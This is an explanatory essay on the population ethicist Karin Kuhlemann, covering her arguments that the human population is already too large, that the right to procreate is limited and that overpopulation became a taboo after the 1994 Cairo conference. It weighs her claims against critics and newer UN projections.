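# Karin Kuhlemann's work on population, rights and catastrophic risk

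## Kuhlemann's career and her route to catastrophic risk

Karin Kuhlemann is a Brazilian-born lawyer and population ethicist who works in London. In three main publications from 2018 to 2020, she argues that the human population is already too large to sustain, that the right to have children is narrower than most people assume, and that people who study catastrophes pay too little attention to population growth. She counts population growth among the "unsexy" risks, which are slow, messy problems that arise from ordinary behaviour. Other philosophers have grouped her 2018 article with the arguments for having at most one child, and researchers on global catastrophe have read her work on risk.

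Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will exist, and which people. Most moral questions are instead about how to treat people whose existence is taken as given. *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* (2022) is about the moral standing of future people in decisions made now, according to the summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophical work. One disagreement in the field is whether to aim for the greatest total welfare or the highest average. Suppose one world has ten billion people with a welfare of 5 each and another has four billion with a welfare of 10 each. Someone who wants the greatest total will choose the first world (50 billion against 40 billion), and someone who wants the highest average will choose the second.

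Kuhlemann works at the applied end of the field, asking what people may claim as a right when they have children and what a government may do about the number of births. Replacement fertility, a measure from demography, matters for both questions. It is the number of births per woman at which each generation is just large enough to replace the one before it. Where few children die, the figure is about 2.1 rather than 2, because boys slightly outnumber girls at birth and some girls do not live to have children. Lee, in a BMJ blog post, gives a world average of 2.3 births per woman, down from 4.9 in 1950, and a South Korean average of 0.72, the lowest in the world. Kuhlemann worries that there are too many people, and objects to the population's size as well as its growth, whereas many commentators see such figures and worry about too few births.

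### Law, a charity and a doctorate

Kuhlemann holds degrees in law, politics and biology, according to the contributors' notes in Almiron and Xifra's *Climate Change Denial and Public Relations* (2020), an essay collection that includes a chapter by her. All her public profiles list her as a lawyer, but none gives an employer or a field of practice.

Kuhlemann's earliest dated role is as a trustee (a member of the governing board) of Population Matters, a British charity, from 2013 to 2017. The charity works on the combined effect of rising population and rising consumption, and its vision is a world in which people live "fairly and sustainably with nature and each other" (*PM Magazine*, 2025). She became a trustee four years before her first documented talk on catastrophic risk, so she had already chosen population as her problem when she came to the risk researchers.

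The status of Kuhlemann's doctorate is less clear. HuffPost's undated author page, *Karin Kuhlemann*, describes her as a PhD candidate at University College London (UCL). The page must be later than September 2017, the date of the latest talk it lists. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge also introduced her as a PhD candidate when it posted a video of another of her talks, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, on 17 April 2019. A month earlier, *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), which she co-authored, gave her affiliation as UCL's Department of Political Science. In the 2020 book, Almiron and Xifra describe her as "currently completing" the dissertation. Stable Planet Alliance's *Karin Kuhlemann*, which is undated, also describes her as a candidate.

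The CORE repository of research papers also has an abstract for *The right to procreate and the legitimate scope of anti-natalist policies* that reads like that of a finished dissertation. It is very probably Kuhlemann's, because the title is almost exactly the topic given in her profiles and the approach is the one they describe. However, the abstract does not prove that a university awarded a degree, and none of the profiles gives her the title of doctor or an academic post.

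Her other roles are advisory. HuffPost lists her on the Board of Advisors of ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. In Idealist's nonprofit listing, *ALLFED Institute*, the organisation says it aims to find and test foods that could withstand a global shock to agriculture, and to help governments and communities use them when a shock comes. This is practical preparation for catastrophe and has no direct bearing on birth rates. Almiron and Xifra write that by 2020 she was advising several groups concerned with population or catastrophic risk, but they don't name any. She is also associate for law and ethics at the Stable Planet Alliance. The Ecological Citizen's undated profile, *Karin Kuhlemann*, describes her only as a "population ethicist and lawyer".

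### The right to procreate and the idea of risking

Several profiles describe the dissertation's subject as the human right to procreate and the legitimate scope of anti-natalist population policies. Anti-natalist policies are public policies meant to lower the number of births, and in principle they range from free contraception to fines. "Legitimate scope" refers to which of these a state may use. That depends largely on how far the right to have children extends, since a state could legitimately use very few such policies if the right were close to absolute.

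Kuhlemann uses an interest theory of rights, under which a person has a right when some part of her wellbeing matters enough to put other people under a duty. This choice matters because the interests of the child, strangers and the parents are the same kind of thing, so a theorist can weigh them against one another when deciding what the parents have a right to. That would be harder with a theory that starts from the parents' freedom to choose.

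The abstract describes having a child as peculiar because a parent, acting alone, creates a person to whom the state and many others will owe duties, and whose needs will draw on finite common resources for a lifetime. Kuhlemann argues that the fact that this happens naturally does not make it fair, or make the new claims "compossible" with existing ones, meaning that everyone could honour all of them together. She finds procreative harm both in overpopulation and inside the family, and complains that human rights writers treat the first as remote and mostly ignore the second. She concludes that respect for fundamental rights requires anti-natalist policies of an appropriate kind, rather than merely permitting them.

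*Universal procreation rights and future generations* (Campbell, Kolk and Mosquera, 2022) reaches a related position by a different route, starting from the demographic fact that childbearing above the replacement level cannot continue forever. If women have three children each and the replacement level is 2.1, every generation is about 1.43 times the size of the last, and after ten generations there are about 35 people for every one at the start. Some later generation will then be unable to exercise a right to three children. Campbell and colleagues derive two constraints on any universal right to procreate, one of compossibility and one of equality. These constraints do not depend on Kuhlemann's further claim that the world is overpopulated today.

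What is more distinctive in her project is the attention to "risking". She uses the word for exposing others to a risk of harm, treated as something that can be wrong in itself. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has injured nobody, yet most people would say that he wronged those he passed on the road. Births raise a similar puzzle in a more diffuse form. No famine traces back to one particular child. If a theory of rights looks only for identifiable victims of identifiable acts, it will find no fault with any single birth, however many births there are. If it counts exposure to risk, it can at least register what the births do together. (The comparison is strained at one point: the drunk driver is dangerous on his own, while one couple's contribution to global scarcity is minute.)

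Her dissertation is linked to catastrophic risk because a theory of risking in reproduction is also a theory about global catastrophe once the possible harm is large enough and falls on enough people. Kuhlemann (2018), in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, makes this connection explicit and ends with what she calls a tentative account of overpopulation as a "pattern of risking".

### Gothenburg and Cambridge

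The researchers she was joining distinguished global catastrophic risks from existential risks. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very severe harm to people across the world, whether or not it could end humanity. An existential risk is the extreme case, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future potential. The term "existential risk" goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, separates these risks from "global endurable risks" by whether humanity could eventually recover. He classes threats to biodiversity, moderate global warming and even a world war with conventional weapons as endurable, but stresses that endurable does not mean acceptable.

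Bostrom's distinction is awkward for Kuhlemann. Much of the damage that campaigners blame on population growth, such as the loss of species, counts as endurable under it, so a researcher who cares most about extinction will give that damage less time. Unsurprisingly, she questions in her essay on risk whether existential risks are dramatically more pressing than other global catastrophic risks.

She first presented the case to this audience, according to the available record, at a workshop in Gothenburg on 7 and 8 September 2017. The workshop was part of *Existential risk to humanity*, a two-month programme run jointly by Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg. The Chalmers press release, *Researchers take a holistic approach to threats to humanity*, announced more than thirty visiting researchers over the two months, with about 80 participants and thirteen lectures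 at the workshop. In the release, Olle Häggström, the mathematical statistician who hosted the programme, argued that existential risks had grown over the previous fifty years, mainly as a side effect of technology and the spread of knowledge. His examples were synthetic biology, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology.

Most of the lectures fitted that outlook. Sandberg (2017), who led the programme's scientific side, lists several on artificial intelligence, one on feeding people without sunlight, and one on what the apparent absence of aliens implies for human survival. Kuhlemann's lecture, *Complexity, creeping normalcy, and conceit: Why certain catastrophic risks are sexier than others*, was partly about why the other lectures covered the topics they did.

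Sandberg also noted that the programme had included a challenge to the "pronatalist/maximiser assumptions" behind some of the reasons for reducing existential risk. These assumptions are roughly that more people are better, so extinction is terrible above all because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Anyone who doubts that more is better needs another reason to care about extinction, and Sandberg mentions "modest futures" as an alternative to grand ones. He does not say who made the challenge, though it would certainly fit Kuhlemann's views.

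On 9 September, the day after the lectures, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute led a discussion that became the paper on long-term trajectories, according to its acknowledgements. Baum and colleagues sort civilisation's possible futures into four classes: it carries on much as now, suffers a catastrophe, changes radically through technology, or expands into space. They also point out that ethical theories differ on what to measure along the way. Some count total welfare and others average welfare, while one type values humanity's survival and flourishing but not its size at any given time. The paper has fourteen authors and is weak evidence of what any one of them believes. For illustration, they use a form of total utilitarianism that counts all welfare equally, whenever it occurs, though some of them reject it, according to a footnote.

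In 2018 Kuhlemann gave a second version of her talk at the Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, CSER's major international conference. She reversed the title so that "sexy" and "unsexy" came first. The organisers had set four themes: the challenges of evaluation, evidence, scope and communication. Her talk bears most directly on scope, because it is about which risks the field overlooks.

The written version appeared in a special issue of the journal *Foresight* that grew out of the Gothenburg programme. CSER's *Existential risk to humanity* lists the issue's ten papers, including Kuhlemann's own essay and the one with Baum. In *Guest editorial*, Häggström and Rhodes (2019) concede that many of the scenarios elsewhere in the issue are rather like science fiction, and that such drama may distract people from slower emergencies already under way. They welcome Kuhlemann's essay as an "effective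 antidote". Editors tend to speak well of their own issue, but Häggström and Rhodes made this concession even though their main concern was the dramatic risks. All ten papers had also passed peer review.

Because the essay appeared online some months before the journal issue, writers cite it under both 2018 and 2019. Her three main publications are, in order:

- 2018: *'Any size population will do?'*, an article in *The Ecological Citizen*, volume 1, number 2, pages 181–9, on why stabilising human numbers is the wrong aim.
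- 29 November 2018 online, and 11 March 2019 in the journal issue: *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, an essay in *Foresight*, volume 21, number 1, pages 35–52, on sexy and unsexy catastrophic risks.
- 2020: *The elephant in the room*, chapter 5 of Almiron and Xifra's book, on the part that interest groups play in making population a taboo subject.

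## Population size and the limits of the right to procreate

Kuhlemann wrote her 2018 article against a common reassurance, that population growth is slowing and so the problem is solving itself. In *'Any size population will do?'*, Kuhlemann (2018) replies that slower growth, or even a stable population, is the wrong thing to aim for. Her argument has four steps:

1. The strain that people put on natural resources depends on how many of them there are and how they live. It does not depend on how fast their number is growing.
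2. So a population that has stopped growing may still be too large.
3. The present population is too large.
4. So the aim should be to make human numbers fall, and not merely to slow or stop their growth.

She does not claim that this is new, and the first two steps are hard to dispute. Nearly all the disagreement is about the third step and what anyone may do to bring about the fourth.

### Absolute numbers and the growth rate

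The world has gained about 80 million people a year since the late 1970s. That is 2% growth for a population of four billion but 1% for a population of eight billion, so the growth rate halves while the yearly addition stays the same. Kuhlemann concedes that the growth rate matters in one respect, because a fast-growing country has to keep building schools, hospitals and houses just to keep the same level of provision. But she thinks only the total number of people matters for finite resources.

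In her analogy, someone lives entirely on withdrawals from a large bank deposit of unknown size, and takes out more than the interest. Nothing goes wrong for years, and the owner may come to think that nothing will. To use invented figures, suppose the account holds 1,000 units and earns 2% a year, and the owner withdraws 40 at the end of each year. The first year's interest is only 20, so the balance drops to 980. After 20 years it is about 514, and after 35 years the account is empty, although the withdrawals never grew. Delay also makes the remedy harsher, because the owner could have lived on 20 a year forever at the start, but after 20 years the interest is only about 10.

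People who trust in technology would answer that humanity can raise the interest rate. Kuhlemann addresses this with a standard formula, impact = population × affluence × technology, where affluence is consumption per person and technology is the damage done per unit of consumption. For example, growth from 8 to 11 billion people raises impact by 37.5% if the other factors stay the same. To cancel that rise, the product of affluence and technology would have to fall by about 27%. To halve the original impact, it would have to fall by 50% with 8 billion people and by about 64% with 11 billion.

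Kuhlemann argues that affluence and technology can each raise or lower environmental impact. Rich people consume more but can pay for cleaner methods, while poor people with no other livelihood may deplete forests and fisheries. Better machines may make a resource last longer or just extract it faster. She borrows the ecologist Aldo Leopold's remark that most technical advances improve the pump rather than the well. She thinks population's effect is simpler, because fewer people have less impact at any given level of affluence and technology.

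That is true, but affluence and technology may also change when the population does. In *Is Less Really More?*, Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2023) weigh the climate benefits of a smaller population against its effects on productivity. In the abstract of a later version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How do declining fertility and climate change interact?* (2025), they argue that fewer people produce fewer new ideas, which is a loss to everyone because any number of people can use the same idea at once. If some of those ideas would have been clean technologies, part of the gain from a smaller population is lost.

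### Food and the present population

Kuhlemann has three replies to the common argument that population is no concern because farmers already grow enough food for ten billion people. First, she argues that present harvests are a poor guide to future ones because farming is wearing out the soil and water it depends on, most productive land is already in use, and climate change may cut yields. Second, most people have to buy their food, so they also need a livelihood, and she cites International Labour Office reports that job creation lags behind the number of new workers. Third, growth may not stop at 11 billion. She mentions a United Nations (UN) scenario of more than 16 billion people in 2100 and knows of no credible proposal for feeding them. The point about jobs is shaky, because additional people also buy things, which creates work for others. The point about depletion is much stronger,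 and it leads into her claim that seven billion people were already too many.

She relies largely on international agencies for that claim. About 30% of fisheries were overfished and a further 60% were "fully fished", meaning at their limit. About 1.4 billion people lived in areas where users pumped out groundwater faster than it refilled. Wildlife numbers fell by more than half during the most recent doubling of the human population. She regards the loss of species as a wrong in itself, but adds that people who care only about humans should object too, because many millions of poor people depend on wildlife for income and as a reserve in bad years.

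This is good evidence that humanity, living as it does now, is using up things it needs. It does not by itself show that there are too many people, because the same figures would improve if people ate differently or fished less. To argue that there are, Kuhlemann uses a definition of overpopulation from Paul and Anne Ehrlich, under which a population is too large when its resources cannot sustain its members "consuming as they can be realistically expected to consume". Her argument therefore depends heavily on what consumption it is realistic to expect.

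The philosopher Philip Cafaro defends much the same approach in The Journal of Population and Sustainability (2026). He argues that no society has shown itself willing to cut consumption radically, so we should judge population size by how people live now, not by how they might live after reforms. He also observes that many environmentalists who reject population policy agree that eight billion people are unsustainable at present levels of consumption and technology. Some want to change consumption and others technology. The dispute is therefore partly about whether population, consumption or technology will be easiest to change, which ecological data alone cannot settle.

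Estimates of a sustainable population depend on the assumed standard of living. Stanbury (2024), in *Population, Climate Change and the Philosopher's Message*, reports a calculation by Lianos and Pseiridis that the Earth can support about 3.1 billion people who each consume $9,000 worth of resources a year. If 8.2 billion people shared the same total, each would have about $3,400 a year. Kuhlemann gives no estimate of her own.

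The economist Kevin Kuruc (2026) rejects her third step more directly, calling the environmental case for welcoming population decline "dramatically overstated". According to the summary in the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Demographic Headwinds* (2026), he holds that natural-resource constraints are weak and becoming less important, so more resources per person would hardly change living standards. If he is right, Kuhlemann's fears for human livelihoods are much less well founded, but her concern for other species still stands, since a country's living standards can rise while its wildlife disappears.

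### The one-child ideal

A population falls in the long run only if fertility stays below the replacement level. The usual proposals for lowering fertility are to educate girls, end discrimination and reduce poverty. Kuhlemann supports these as matters of justice, but she denies that they are necessary for reducing fertility or can be relied on to reduce it fast enough. As she reads the research, fertility stays high mainly because people want large families, and because many do not use contraception even where they can get it, often for religious or cultural reasons. Social norms influence both. She cites television and radio serials that have changed attitudes to family size. She also blames scientists and campaigners who avoid the subject for leaving it to those who want more births.

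Kuhlemann recommends a one-child family as the norm. She argues that only a greater benefit can justify a large risk, and that our reluctance to change our habits is too trivial a reason to endanger younger generations and whole species. This makes the trade-off look easier than it is, because for many parents a second child is one of the most important things in their lives.

Kuhlemann also needs a reason for choosing one child, since an average of 1.5 would reduce the population too. The reason is presumably speed. Stanbury cites a calculation by Bradshaw and Brook that a worldwide move to one child per woman by 2045 would reduce the population to about 3.45 billion by 2100. But the ideal could only be temporary, because each generation would be slightly less than half the size of the one before. After five generations, there would be fewer than three births for every hundred today. Kuhlemann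 sets no target size, so she cannot say when people should go back to having two children. She also does not say whether one child is a maximum for everyone or an average that allows some people larger families when others have no children.

### A right to create new right-holders

Kuhlemann does not discuss the right to procreate in the 2018 article. In her 2020 chapter, she argues against the view that the right is virtually absolute, which she attributes to the 1994 population conference in Cairo.

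Kuhlemann argues that all rights, even mere liberties, take resources to put into effect, because a freedom is worth little to someone who is starving or unprotected. Rights also conflict, either because they require incompatible actions or because there are not enough resources to honour them all. Every child brings new claims on common resources, a point she also makes in her dissertation abstract, so an unconditional right to have children would let parents add claims whatever happened to the existing ones. She concludes that the right must be conditional, limited, or both.

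Kuhlemann anticipates the objection that children grow up, work and pay taxes, and so add to the resources used to meet everyone's rights. She says population growth will normally undermine rights unless a "genuine" growth in resources matches it, and she does not count resources taken from another place or from the future. For example, a government that pays for new schools by selling water from a shrinking aquifer has only moved the shortage to a later generation.

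The argument works against an absolute right, but this is a modest result. Kuhlemann herself lists seven philosophers, including Onora O'Neill and Sarah Conly, who have argued that the right is or may be limited. The argument also does not establish where the limit lies, since a limit of five children would meet the objection to an unconditional right as well as a limit of one. To justify a limit of one child, Kuhlemann has to rely again on the 2018 article's factual claims about what the Earth can sustain.

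A limited right to procreate, a moral duty to limit family size and a coercive population policy are different things, though they are easily confused. If the right is limited, a person cannot insist on having as many children as she likes simply because it is her right. If there is a moral duty, she does wrong by having more than a certain number. If the policy is coercive, the state penalises or prevents further births. People can act wrongly within their rights, as a rich man may do if he never gives to charity. Even where someone has no right to do something, any way the state has of stopping her may be worse than letting her do it.

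Kuhlemann explicitly defends the limited right. She comes close to defending a duty, since she describes humanity's effect on the natural world as a "reckless" wrong to people who depend on it and asks for a shared sense of responsibility. Still, she recommends an ideal and does not say that every couple with two children has acted wrongly. Her two publications differ on coercion. In 2018 she relies on persuasion, but in 2020 she writes that without "coercive constraints" it is wishful thinking to expect the vast majority to give up, for the common good, the family size they want. She evidently thinks persuasion is not enough, but she proposes no fine, quota or other penalty in either publication, so it is unclear what she would put in its place. In her dissertation abstract she likewise calls for anti-natalist policies of an appropriate kind.

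### Newer population projections

Kuhlemann took her forecasts from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects* (2015). The UN then expected the world's population to rise from 7.3 billion to 11.2 billion in 2100, and saw only a 23% chance that growth would end before then. Her figure of 16 billion came from a scenario in which women everywhere had, on average, half a child more than the UN expected.

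The outlook has changed a good deal since. The central forecast in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* is that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the probability of a peak this century at 80%. Other forecasters expect an earlier peak. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author put it at nine billion people in 2056, according to *New study: global fertility may fall below replacement in 2026*, an article in the Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026).

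Parts of the 2018 article are out of date. Kuhlemann wrote that there was "no end in sight" to growth and that the UN kept having to raise its projections, but the UN has since lowered them. Her third reply about food is now much weaker, because a population of 16 billion in 2100 looks very unlikely. In the formula for impact, growth from 8.2 to 10.3 billion adds about 26%, whereas her figure of 11 billion implied 37.5%.

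Her central argument still holds, because it never depended on continued growth. If seven billion people were too many, a peak of nine billion is too. Cafaro credits her with the point that a stable population is not necessarily sustainable, and uses it against those who think the problem is solving itself. He adds that the world still gains about 70 million people a year, and that forecasts of a peak assume wider use of contraception, which someone has to pay for. Even so, the new figures weaken the case for a campaign, because more than half of all countries already have fertility below the replacement level without anyone having persuaded their people of a one-child ideal. Kuhlemann can still object that the decline will come too late and be too small.

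### How slowly lower fertility acts

Her own proposal would also have difficulty working quickly. Most of the women who will give birth over the next 25 years are already alive, and they are numerous. The United Nations attributes 79% of the growth it expects by 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to the young age structure left by past growth. This part of the growth would occur even if fertility fell immediately to the replacement level.

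Budolfson and colleagues base an objection on this delay. They argue that a change in fertility starting today would affect population size only after many decades, when, on current projections, each person will cause far lower emissions. They add that if humanity eventually removes more carbon dioxide from the air than it emits, a larger population might even mean less warming. Kuruc makes the same case in a summary by the Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2026), arguing that it is too late for fertility to change the population much this century, and that by the end of the century population size will no longer make much difference to eventual warming.

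Stanbury is more hopeful, writing that half a child fewer per woman could deliver almost a third of the emissions savings needed to avoid catastrophic climate change. But he draws on work from 2010 and 2016, and David Samways, the editor of The Journal of Population and Sustainability, points out that the steep fall in the cost of solar power and batteries has changed such calculations. Poor countries may now develop without burning as much fossil fuel as earlier forecasters assumed.

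Samways nevertheless rejects the objection, arguing that if lower fertility takes decades to work, that is a reason to start sooner. His reply is right about some kinds of damage and wrong about others. Once emissions per person are close to zero, the number of people hardly affects total emissions, so an early start on population would have gained little. But nobody expects the farmland needed to feed a person to shrink to nothing, and Samways cites estimates that agricultural production must at least double between 2009 and the middle of the century. Species that die out in the meantime are also gone for good, as Kuhlemann stresses. The delay is thus a strong argument against treating population policy as climate policy, but a much weaker one against her worries about wildlife, soil and water.

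### Coercion and the one-child message

Governments trying to reduce births have often used force, usually against people with little power to resist. Stanbury notes that under China's one-child policy, families selected against daughters, and about 116 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a global average of 107. Stanbury also reports that as recently as 2014, lower-caste women in India, women in Californian prisons, and women with HIV in Africa and Latin America faced coercive sterilisation programmes.

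Kuhlemann hardly discusses this record. She leaves it out of the 2018 article, and in 2020 mentions only concern about the design of India's programmes and unease about China's. She could reply that a social ideal is not a law, and that fertility can fall a long way without force. South Korea's fertility fell very low with no legal limit on family size. Her remark about coercive constraints makes this reply harder to give than it would have been in 2018.

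Stanbury objects to what he calls the one-child message, whether or not a law backs it, and quotes the end of Kuhlemann's article as one example. He accepts for the sake of argument that the world is overpopulated. In an unequal society, he argues, women will bear most of the scrutiny and guilt, and poor women more than rich ones because they often have less control over whether they become pregnant. People of colour already hear that they should have fewer children. A one-child norm could threaten the cultural survival of an indigenous people whose numbers colonisers have already reduced. Parents who get only one chance may try to select the "best" child, which could send disabled people the message that others do not value them. Stanbury would rather philosophers helped people think about what kind of parent and person they want to be, and left the number of children to them.

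Kuhlemann could answer that women already live under norms about family size, and that the existing norms often harm them more. She regards high fertility as a formidable obstacle to women's equality. She could also doubt that a list of questions for reflection would do much to change a community's idea of a normal family. Stanbury himself foresees the complaint that his proposal is too weak.

Part of his objection still stands. Norms work through approval and shame. Kuhlemann expects most of the growth after 2050 to come from high-fertility countries, where many women are poor, consume very little and cannot easily get contraception. Yet these women would have to change the most to meet a one-child ideal. Kuhlemann could direct the message at rich countries first, where each additional person consumes the most, but fertility in most of them is already below replacement.

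## Why she thinks overpopulation became a taboo subject

Stanbury complains that talk of overpopulation falls hardest on poor women and people of colour. In *The elephant in the room*, her 2020 chapter in Almiron and Xifra's book on climate change denial, Kuhlemann argues that complaints of this kind have done more than any other to silence discussion of the subject.

She distinguishes denial from taboo. People in denial claim that overpopulation is not happening or is not serious. A taboo makes it morally wrong to suggest that it is. Either can occur without the other. Kuruc's argument that the environmental worry is overstated counts as denial under Kuhlemann's definition, but it doesn't enforce a taboo. A scientist who thinks there are too many people, but keeps quiet for fear of being called a racist, obeys the taboo without denying anything.

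"Denial" is a loaded word here because it likens doubts about overpopulation to rejecting measurements that show the climate is warming. By Kuhlemann's own definition, overpopulation is partly a judgement about likely consumption.

### Malthus and his critics

Kuhlemann traces the quarrel over population back to the 1790s. William Godwin and Nicolas de Condorcet, whom she calls utopians, thought that people were naturally prudent and kind. They expected that people freed from unjust institutions would stop having children well before their numbers became a problem, and that ingenuity would solve any shortage. Thomas Malthus attacked this optimism in an anonymous pamphlet of 1798, the first version of his essay on population. He argued that when a good harvest or a new technique makes people better off, they have more children, until there is again too little land or work to go round. Unless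 people limit births, hunger, disease and war will keep their numbers down. Kuhlemann reads him as explaining why poverty kept coming back, not as predicting an apocalypse.

Godwin and his supporters blamed poverty on injustice, and some accused Malthus of blaming the poor for their misfortunes. Kuhlemann sees that accusation as an early form of the modern taboo on discussing overpopulation.

Malthus's remedy was sexual abstinence, because he regarded contraception as a vice. The utilitarian followers of Jeremy Bentham accepted his diagnosis but favoured contraception instead. Francis Place, a tailor with fifteen children, founded the birth control movement. After finding a strangled baby under a tree in a London park, John Stuart Mill, still in his teens, spent a night in prison for giving working-class women leaflets about contraception. Mill thought smaller families would bring workers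 full employment and high wages.

This is a useful reminder that radicals and reformers once worried about population size. But Malthus's theory has held up poorly as an explanation of poverty. In the 1970s and 1980s, population growth and growth in income per person were almost uncorrelated across developing countries. Kuhlemann can still argue that some of those countries got richer by using up soil and water, but that is a different argument from Malthus's, which was about wages.

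### What the delegates agreed at Cairo

The decisive event in her history is the International Conference on Population and Development, which the United Nations held in Cairo in September 1994. She describes it as a population summit at which governments decided to stop talking about population, and she holds three groups responsible:

- Growthists are the politicians, business people and economists who think a growing population is good in itself or good for the economy.
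- Religious conservatives regard contraception and abortion as sins and trust that God will provide for the children.
- Social justice activists, her loose label for the New Left, European Green parties and some women's groups, thought that injustice and the consumption of the rich were the real problems.

She considers the activists sincere but blames them most, because they made it shameful to mention a population problem, while the other two groups only denied that there was one. Growthists then used the same reproach.

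Kuhlemann writes that the Cairo consensus made it wrong to treat population growth as anything but a symptom of poverty, poor education and inequality. The agreement itself, the UN's Programme of Action, does not support this description. The delegates listed "unprecedented growth in population" among the causes of environmental damage. They called an early end to growth a "crucial" contribution to sustainable development, and expected their programme to keep the world's population below the 9.8 billion then forecast for 2050. They also accepted that a government could legitimately have demographic goals, as long as it did not turn them into quotas for family-planning staff.

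They also did not make the right to procreate virtually absolute, as Kuhlemann claims they did. They wrote that couples and individuals may decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have, and should consider the needs of their living and future children and their responsibilities to the community. This recognised something like a moral duty while rejecting coercive policy. Kuhlemann could fairly make the separate objection that a duty nobody may enforce will not change much.

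Her account of how people understood the agreement is better supported. The political scientist Jason Finkle, in *Impact of the 1994 International Conference on Population and Development*, writes that concern about population size was "lost in the shuffle". More than 1,500 non-governmental organisations had influenced the process, and he says they paid little serious attention to the causes or consequences of population growth. The aim of population programmes shifted from a society's development to individuals' welfare, above all women's. Sen (1995), writing from a feminist point of view in *The World Programme of Action*, describes much the same change, from demographic targets to women's rights and health.

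It is less clear that this amounted to silencing. Hodgson and Watkins, historians of population policy, describe a bargain in which people worried about growth accepted equality for women as the way to a stable population, and feminists gave lukewarm support in return for an ally and more money for women's health. That fits the evidence better than Kuhlemann's account of activists and religious conservatives joining forces, because the two groups were fighting each other over abortion. The Vatican recorded a general reservation about the whole chapter on reproductive rights.

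Kuhlemann also blames the taboo for a sharp fall in funding for family planning. *Confronting the United Nations' pro-growth agenda* (Bajaj, Crist and Stade, 2024), which draws heavily on her chapter, puts the fall at 35%. Yet the Cairo delegates had asked for a very rapid expansion of family planning, with universal access by 2015, so donors who cut their budgets were ignoring the agreement. They may have found this easier once nobody was telling them that population growth was an emergency, but the timing alone cannot prove it.

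### Whether there is a taboo

Some critics think the subject was never taboo. In *The Real Elephant in the Room*, Fletcher (2022) points out that academics, politicians, UN agencies and large foundations have complained about overpopulation for more than a century. The biologist E. O. Wilson complains about it on the first page of one of his books. Fletcher is struck by how often these writers present the topic as one that nobody dares to mention. He calls this a "public secret", the anthropologist Michael Taussig's term for something widely known that people keep revealing as if it were hidden.

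There is plenty to support him. A German book from the bpb, the federal agency for civic education, quotes the website of the country's development ministry, which calls for slower growth in the world's population. The UN's own climate panel names population growth as one of the two strongest drivers of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels over the previous decade. The complaint of silence continues regardless. The environmentalist Jonathon Porritt, in *Breaking the Population Taboo*, makes it again in 2026, because the tributes on David Attenborough's hundredth birthday barely mentioned his work on population. (Birthday tributes leave out a great deal.)

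However, a subject can be taboo even if some people discuss it, as long as they risk disapproval for doing so. The best evidence that they do comes from Kallis (2022), who is on the other side of the argument and favours shrinking the economy on egalitarian grounds. *Toward Policy Specificity* says that population remains a taboo "for many of us", partly because they do not want to be associated with people who are hostile to immigrants. So there probably is a taboo among left-leaning environmentalists and academics, but Kuhlemann makes a much broader claim, that scientists, journalists and policy makers in general have "studiously avoided" calling population growth a problem.

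### The growthist memeplex

Kuhlemann wants to explain why the denial is so durable as well. She uses Richard Dawkins's word "meme", an idea that passes from person to person much as a gene passes from parent to child. A memeplex is a set of memes that support one another, and the growthist one has five parts:

1. Endless economic growth: the economy can and should grow forever. A growing economy needs more workers and customers, and promises to provide for them.
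2. Bigger is better: more people bring wealth, innovation and military strength, so the results of high fertility look like success.
3. Fear of shrinkage: a smaller or older population will be weak and at the mercy of its rivals. Anyone who doubts the first two ideas now has a reason to be afraid of acting on the doubt.
4. Pronatalism: normal people feel an irresistible urge to have children and build their lives around them. If so, there is no point in asking them to have fewer, and the growth that the other ideas call for will keep coming.
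5. Cornucopianism: human beings are too inventive for any shortage to stop them.

The fifth idea, cornucopianism, is the most important. It is the belief that somebody will invent a way to provide the resources for all this growth. Without it, she thinks, anyone with a basic grasp of science would ask where those resources will come from. She believes almost everyone has absorbed some of these ideas, usually without noticing.

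If Kuhlemann's explanation is right, the popularity of growth does not count in its favour, since people would believe in it either way. But explaining why people hold a belief does not show that it is false. A child may believe that the Earth is round only because a teacher said so. Each of the five ideas therefore needs separate evidence, and some hold up better than others. It is very hard to believe that the economy can grow forever in material terms. But the claim that more people produce more new ideas is a serious one in economics, as Budolfson and colleagues show, and a population with low fertility does have more pensioners for each worker.

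A critic could just as easily turn her method against her by describing a Malthusian memeplex, made up of the beliefs that resources are about to run out, that technology only postpones the crisis, that people will never restrain themselves, and that anyone who disagrees is in denial. The last belief would protect the others from objections, much as cornucopianism protects growthism from questions about resources.

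### The demographic invisible hand

The chapter's most important argument, which does not depend on memes, concerns Adam Smith's "invisible hand", the idea that people pursuing their own gain in a market can end up benefiting everyone. When this works, it works through prices. If wheat runs short, its price rises, so buyers use less and farmers plant more, even if none of them are thinking of the common good.

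Kuhlemann thinks all three groups believe in some form of "demographic invisible hand", her term for the idea that free individual choices about children add up to a good population size. Growthists trust the market to produce this result, religious conservatives trust God, and activists trust the good sense of people who are free from poverty and oppression. She objects that no price guides these choices as it would in a market. A couple considering a third child are not charged for the water and farmland the child will need at other people's expense, and those people have no market in which to bargain with the couple.

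This is slightly overstated, because housing, schooling and lost earnings make children expensive for parents, and these costs are one reason fertility falls as countries industrialise. But her argument still holds, because what parents pay does not reflect the effects on strangers and later generations.

The result is a collective action problem, in which each person does what is best for herself and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose there are 1,000 families, and each would gain 10 from having one more child. Each additional child causes a total loss of 20 shared equally among the families, or 0.02 per family. If only one family has another child, it gains 10 and loses 0.02, so it is 9.98 better off. If all 1,000 do, each gains 10 but loses 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, and is 10 worse off than if none had. A family can't help itself by abstaining alone, because if the other 999 have another child,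 it loses 19.98 by abstaining and only 10 by joining in. That is why Kuhlemann says everyone makes a small contribution and nobody is a villain.

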